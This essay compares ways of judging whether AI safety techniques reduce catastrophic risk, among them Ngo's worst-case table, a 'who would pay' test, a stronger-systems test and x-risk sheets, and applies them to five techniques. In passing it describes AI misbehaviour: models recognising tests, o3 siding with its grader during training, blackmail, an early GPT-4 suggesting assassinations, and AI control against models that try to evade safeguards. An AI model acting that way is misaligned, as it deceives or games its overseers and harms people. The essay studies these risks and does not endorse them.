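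Ngo sorts research by its approach. One of his criteria is whether the research targets a model's worst behaviour or its average behaviour. Most machine learning research raises average performance, but people who fear a catastrophe care more about the rare occasion when a model does something terrible, probably when it predicts that nobody will notice.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use a scale that shows why the market rewards one more than the other. If p is the chance that things go right, then

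nines of reliability = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Customers notice when a chatbot goes from answering 90% of questions correctly to 99%, but hardly any would notice if an agent's rate of disastrous actions fell from one in a million tasks to one in 100 million. If agents carry out a billion tasks a day, though, that second improvement would reduce disastrous actions from 1,000 a day to ten.

Ngo's other criterion is whether research tries to understand a model's cognition or only its outputs. He compares machine learning with psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner explained animal and human behaviour through reward and punishment, and thought nobody could study mental states scientifically. Behaviourism struggled to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard. Ngo expects a similar problem with AI, because when a model behaves consistently across many different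 tasks, its next action becomes hard to predict without knowing its goals.

His table combines the two criteria, with a typical example in each cell. "Pessimistic case" is a halfway step between average and worst.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
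| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling means training bigger models, and optimisation science studies the training algorithms. AI control designs safeguards that should hold even if the model tries to get around them. Agent foundations is theoretical work on what it means for something to have goals and act on them. Ngo reserves "alignment research" for work near the bottom right corner and "capabilities research" for work near the top left, with a spectrum in between.

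He admits the placements are subjective, and his placement of RLHF is debatable. InstructGPT's training rewarded answers that contractors liked on fairly ordinary requests, which looks like average-case work. Refusal training fits the middle column better.

A good position in the table doesn't mean that a technique works. A theory of agency doesn't reduce risk if nobody can apply it to a real model. Techniques in the bottom right corner can also have capability externalities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on agent foundations, kept its research secret partly because it thought the results might help people build more capable AI.

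A more serious objection is that most practical progress comes from engineers who fix failures as they find them. If each partial fix slightly lowers the chance of catastrophe, it would be a mistake to neglect those fixes in favour of a deep understanding that may arrive too late. A reviewer of Ngo's post partly meets this objection by suggesting "robust" and "fragile" in place of "worst-case" and "average-case". A fragile method is good enough if people can tolerate some failures and repair the system after each one, but a robust method is necessary if they can't tolerate even one. This distinction seems more useful because the kind of method needed depends on the danger. Anthropic can repair its weapons filters after a harmless tester finds a jailbreak, but the repair would come too late if the first person to beat them released a pathogen.

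The same reviewer points out that research on a model's internals can still be superficial. For instance, the internal check in Anthropic's newest filter does not show what the model is trying to do.

Some researchers prefer to classify work by motive, counting as alignment research anything done mainly to make AI aligned. By this definition, a team that trains a more powerful model to study its dangers is doing alignment research. Motives are also hard to check, so a funder who used this definition would end up rewarding applicants for claiming the right ones.

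### Whether a company would pay for the work anyway

By 2026 some people who fear an AI catastrophe had begun to complain that charitable money was paying for product development. They argued that evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring are useful, but that any company selling AI needs them and can pay for them. They compared this to charities funding safety research on self-driving cars, which makes the cars safer and so leads more people to buy them sooner.

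Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, develop this test for governments and foundations. They recommend supporting the alignment work that reduces the most risk relative to the usefulness it adds, mainly because companies are likely to neglect it. Their examples include making systems averse to gaining power, detecting unusual behaviour, and building small demonstrations of misalignment for researchers to study. They don't rule out work with commercial value, since a funder with enough money would run out of neglected projects. Some reviewers of the paper disagreed with the examples, which suggests that even experts find the ratio of risk reduction to usefulness hard to judge.

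The who-would-pay test is better for judging grants than techniques, because a grant's effect on risk depends on what would have happened without it. If a company would have built the same filter a month later, the grant removes only one month's worth of risk, however much the filter removes over its lifetime. A technique can therefore fail the test and still be the most important safeguard in use.

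Guest and colleagues give several reasons why companies may also do too little of the work they pay for. A company that spends heavily on reducing large risks may fall behind its competitors. Usefulness is easier to see and measure than risk. And a company may keep much of the profit from its AI but bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, although Guest and colleagues did not estimate how large a part.

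A safety filter can be worth much more to society than to the company that builds it. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and a filter lowers its probability by 0.01 percentage points. The filter is worth $1 billion to society. But the shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so the same reduction in risk is worth at most $100 million to them. If the filter costs $300 million, the company will build it only if it also brings in at least $200 million of business. A cheaper filter that reduces risk less might bring in just as much.

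Companies may also do the work too late. Suppose misuse carries a 0.01% chance of catastrophe each month, and a filter would halve that chance. If outside funding gets the filter built nine months earlier, it prevents 0.045 percentage points of risk, even though the company would eventually have paid for the filter itself. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to stop its models from attacking strangers' computers, but it introduced its new blocking monitors after the break-ins of 2026.

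The test can also fail in the other direction, since work that no company would fund may be useless or harmful. Guest and colleagues warn of a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a company will accept a 1% risk of disaster and the public would accept only 0.1%. A charity funds a technique that lowers a model's risk from 2% to 0.5%. The company, which had been holding the model back, now releases it, and the risk rises from zero to 0.5%. Filters that make a release possible create the same problem, but the charity's good intentions make it harder to notice here. Guest and colleagues' main remedy is a regulator with the power to block releases.

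### Whether it would hold for much stronger systems

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) argues that making Claude friendly is a different problem from making it safe to build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything. It also argues that progress on the first problem, which is easier, has given much of the field a false sense of security. By this standard, a technique counts as reducing catastrophic risk only if it would keep a system safe once the system had become far stronger than its overseers.

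The essay's main reason for doubting evidence from today's models is that a superhuman system would undermine the experiments. Scientists usually assume that what they study is not trying to fool them, but a superhuman system could recognise the experiment, fake the data or produce results designed to persuade. Scientists also learn by repeating experiments that fail, which is impossible if one failure ends the world. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has already shown a mild version of the first problem by often recognising Anthropic's tests.

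The essay estimates that only tens of people worldwide concentrate on the main obstacles to aligning a superintelligence. It gives commercial reasons why so few work on this harder problem. Aligning a product makes it more useful immediately, suits the skills AI companies already have, produces quick results and is easier for funders to judge.

A commenter on the essay proposed a more precise distinction, which the essay's author accepted as better. *Local alignment* means good evidence that a system behaves well within a known range of conditions. *Asymptotic alignment* means reason to believe that uncertainty about the system's alignment shrinks as the system does more work, including work on its successors.

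The difference matters if each generation of AI helps to build the next. Let fᵢ be the chance that generation i loses the safety of the one before. Then

P(still safe after n generations) = (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

If every generation of models has a 5% chance of failure, the chance of still being safe is 60% after ten generations and 36% after 20. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the chance of still being safe never falls below 90%. A buyer who uses one model for a year might be content with either pattern, but only the second is acceptable for a long series of stronger systems.

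Researchers can run a weak version of the test now, as Anthropic did when it tried its automated fixes for alignment failures on larger models. The fixes still worked, but even the larger models were much weaker than their overseers.

One objection is that the standard is unreachable. According to the essay, a system isn't aligned in the original sense if somebody can use it to write code that jailbreaks other models into doing dangerous research. A commenter replied that a well-meaning model might have good reason to write such code, because researchers need to produce a jailbreak before they can defend against it. A model shut in a box can't check whether this is the real purpose, even if it is told so. The essay's author answered that the requirement may seem unreasonable but is probably necessary for surviving superintelligence indefinitely. The standard could be both unreachable and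 necessary, in which case the sensible conclusion would be not to build a superintelligence, rather than to build one with whatever techniques are available.

Another commenter argued that the model doesn't have to provide all the protection, because governments could use surveillance to stop people developing dangerous AI, as they do with nuclear weapons. How much a model has to withstand depends on such measures. A superintelligence that anyone could download and retrain would have to resist retraining by every malicious person in the world, which is probably impossible, but much less would be enough if a few closely watched organisations held it. This argument is the best objection to applying the test to techniques one at a time, because a safeguard that works for only two more generations of models may still give governments time to set up controls.

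Researchers who expect gradual progress also see less need for a technique that works permanently. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, from early 2026, reports that several had become more optimistic because developers can correct mistakes as they go. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had lowered an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks safeguards can improve gradually as the models do. But Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman.

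Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem, but called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). These views are compatible because good behaviour from today's models is evidence only of local alignment. Both remarks came before the break-ins of summer 2026, which weakened even that evidence.

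It makes more sense to treat the answer as a probability than as a pass or fail. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He has returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he thinks has the most promising backup plan.

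Christiano also explains how groups of techniques could fail together. Adjustments to training would all fail if very capable models always learned to pursue whatever their graders reward. Monitoring would fail once people could no longer recognise a malicious act even when someone pointed it out. Tests and interpretability might detect misalignment for longer, but developers may have no good way to respond, because they would have to rely on the same training and monitoring. Combining several of these methods therefore offers less protection than it seems to.

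In the remaining 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work in principle, though Christiano thinks companies might still apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. Some readers found his estimate much too generous. One argued that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning on examples of good behaviour, and that there is very little reason to expect this to work on a superintelligence. Anyone who roughly accepts Christiano's estimate, however, has reason both to improve today's methods and to look for replacements.

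### Naming the hazard and the path

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to explain how their own work would prevent a catastrophe, so they designed a 15-question *x-risk sheet* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Researchers name the hazards their work reduces, describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life, and describe a way it might speed up dangerous AI. Other questions are boxes to tick, such as whether the method depends heavily on human supervision, and no single answer determines whether the work reduces existential risk.

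One of the example sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in concerns adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to fool it. The hazard is a powerful AI system that exploits flaws in the measure it has to maximise, much as a model trained with RLHF can find answers that the reward model overrates. Because such a system acts like an attacker, training the measure to withstand attacks makes it harder to exploit. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that the attacks in the original research, small changes to the pixels of a picture, may turn out to be irrelevant to this problem, so a reader can see which step in the argument is most likely to be wrong.

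Two of the boxes penalize opposite kinds of work. One asks whether the work advances general goals, which include helpfulness and executing clear instructions, so instruction tuning does badly. The other asks whether the method greatly reduces capability or "economic utility". Adversarial training does badly on this one because it makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs and more expensive to train. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a large reduction as evidence that companies won't use a method unless regulation requires it.

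Under the who-would-pay test, a high cost counts in favour of a project because it shows that the work needs outside money. But an expensive safeguard may need a charity to fund the research and then a law to make companies use it. If a charity funds the research with no prospect of such a law, companies may never use the results.

Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against requiring the sheet to show a direct path from a piece of research to a particular failure, since accidents in complex systems usually have many causes. They also count indirect effects, such as cheaper safety features or a better safety culture. This is realistic about accidents, but it makes the sheet much easier to satisfy, because researchers can claim that almost any project improves safety culture.

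Some safety researchers feared that widespread use of the sheets would increase safetywashing, because researchers whose work had nothing to do with catastrophe would feel obliged to invent a connection. Defenders replied that people already make such claims in conversation and blog posts, where they can adjust the story to suit each audience, and that a written answer is easier to criticise. They also suggested requiring a sheet only from papers that claim to be about safety or ask for safety funding. That seems a fair compromise, provided someone reads the answers. Guest and colleagues similarly recommend that projects seeking money for alignment explain how they reduce risk, and that critics then look for flaws in the explanation.

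Christiano's case for ARC shows what a good answer can look like. ARC wants to find detailed explanations of why a trained network behaves as it does, use them to predict its behaviour in new situations, and use those predictions to train it better. He gives this about a 10% chance of fully succeeding before AI makes human researchers obsolete. Taking other benefits into account, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover by 0.4 percentage points, from 20% to 19.6%. These numbers are guesses, and they may be biased because he is recruiting staff. But he estimates the effect on risk directly, so sceptics can say which numbers they reject.

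### The criteria applied to five techniques

The table lists a verdict for each technique on each criterion. "Training on reasons" is the method that reduced blackmail by teaching Claude to give ethical advice. The verdicts are judgements, and someone with the same evidence could reasonably disagree with a few of them.

| Technique | Does it target the worst case, and cognition? | Would a company pay anyway? | Would it hold for much stronger systems? | Is there a clear hazard and path? |
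|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Mostly no. It rewards good answers to typical requests and looks only at outputs. | Yes. Customers want models that do as they ask. | Doubtful. People can reward only what they can judge. | Weak. Misunderstood instructions are a real hazard, but the sheet counts following them as a general capability. |
| Refusal training | Partly. It covers rare, dangerous requests, but only by shaping outputs. | Mostly. Offensive answers cost sales, while refusals about pathogens win few customers. | No. It limits what users can get, not what a system does for ends of its own. | Yes for weapons, since a novice may need the missing steps. Most other refusals have no such path. |
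| Weapons filters | Worst case yes, cognition barely. The newest one reads activations without explaining them. | Partly. A filter can make a release possible, but Anthropic's have also annoyed customers. | No. A far stronger system could disguise dangerous content or act without a user. | Yes. An attacker asks for help with a weapon and doesn't get it. |
| Interpretability audits | Yes. They look inside a model for misbehaviour it may be hiding. | Partly. Companies buy debugging, but an audit can make a new product look worse. | Unknown. An audit might find a problem that nobody can fix. | Yes, with a gap. The company has to act on the findings. |
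| Training on reasons | Partly. It aims at unfamiliar situations, but researchers judge it mainly by behaviour. | Probably. Businesses want agents they can trust, though near copies of the test would also have fixed the score. | Unknown. A model that seeks reward might only imitate the reasons. | Yes. An agent that understands why blackmail is wrong may avoid other harmful shortcuts. |

The criteria conflict most over weapons filters, which have the clearest path to preventing a catastrophe but almost no chance of restraining a superintelligence. Whether they count as risk reduction depends on how much someone fears misuse. If the main danger is that a chatbot helps a few people make a pathogen within the next few years, it hardly matters that filters would be useless against a system that doesn't exist yet. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the main danger could count filters as slightly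 harmful, because they help companies sell models, and the revenue funds stronger ones.

People disagree about refusal training in much the same way. The who-would-pay test suggests that a funder can ignore it, which is right for training a model to refuse racist jokes. But refusing requests about weapons matters a great deal to someone who fears misuse, particularly if the model has no filter. Ngo's criteria help here by distinguishing a team trying to eliminate the last few dangerous answers from one trying to improve the average answer.

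Instruction tuning does poorly on all the criteria, but people who fear different risks still disagree about it. For someone who mainly fears misalignment in the next few generations of AI, a system that reliably does what its developers intend would remove most of the danger, even though companies would have built it anyway. Someone who mainly fears misuse has reason to worry about instruction tuning. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but it was more dangerous than an untuned model because it was better aligned with its users. For someone who fears superintelligence, the value of instruction tuning depends on whether it meets Christiano's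 condition of leading to methods that work where people can't judge the answers.

Interpretability audits satisfy Ngo's criteria better than anything else in the table, but they have almost no value against misuse because they are designed to find faults in the model, not malicious users. They are most useful against near-term misalignment, since a company that finds a hidden problem in a model of roughly human ability can retrain it, restrict it or wait. With a much stronger model, retraining may no longer work by the time of the audit, and the audit's value then depends on whether anyone is willing to stop. People who fear superintelligence should therefore rate audits highly if they expect governments to act on a warning, and prefer work like ARC's if they expect the warning to be ignored.

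Near-term misalignment and superintelligence are hardest to separate in the case of training on reasons. The stronger-systems test can't settle this case because nobody knows whether a model's reasons would survive as it became more capable. A commenter on *the ml ontology and the alignment ontology* argues that if very powerful AI is coming soon, the alignment of current models matters more directly. That is plausible because today's models would then be closely related to the dangerous ones and would help to build them. One critic of the stronger-systems test asks whether each new model might hold its principles more deeply than the last. If so, the chance of failure would fall with each generation, as asymptotic alignment requires. But in the experiment on o3, the model sided with its grader more and more as training went on, and if that is typical, the chance of failure would rise.

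Beliefs about the danger can change the ranking considerably, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two people put the total risk of catastrophe at 10%. They agree that filters remove 30% of the risk from misuse but no other risk, and that audits remove 10% of the risk from near-term misalignment and 2% of the risk from superintelligence.

| | Mainly fears misuse | Mainly fears superintelligence |
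|---|---|---|
| Risk from misuse | 7% | 1% |
| Risk from near-term misalignment | 2% | 2% |
| Risk from superintelligence | 1% | 7% |
| Value of filters, in percentage points | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Value of audits, in percentage points | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The person who mainly fears misuse thinks filters are almost ten times as valuable as audits, while the other slightly prefers audits. They could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about which technique mainly improves the product.

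Whether outsiders should pay for safety work depends on what companies will do anyway, so beliefs about the danger don't settle it. A government that fears biological weapons most might still leave Claude's filters to Anthropic, which already builds them, and spend its money on screening DNA orders.
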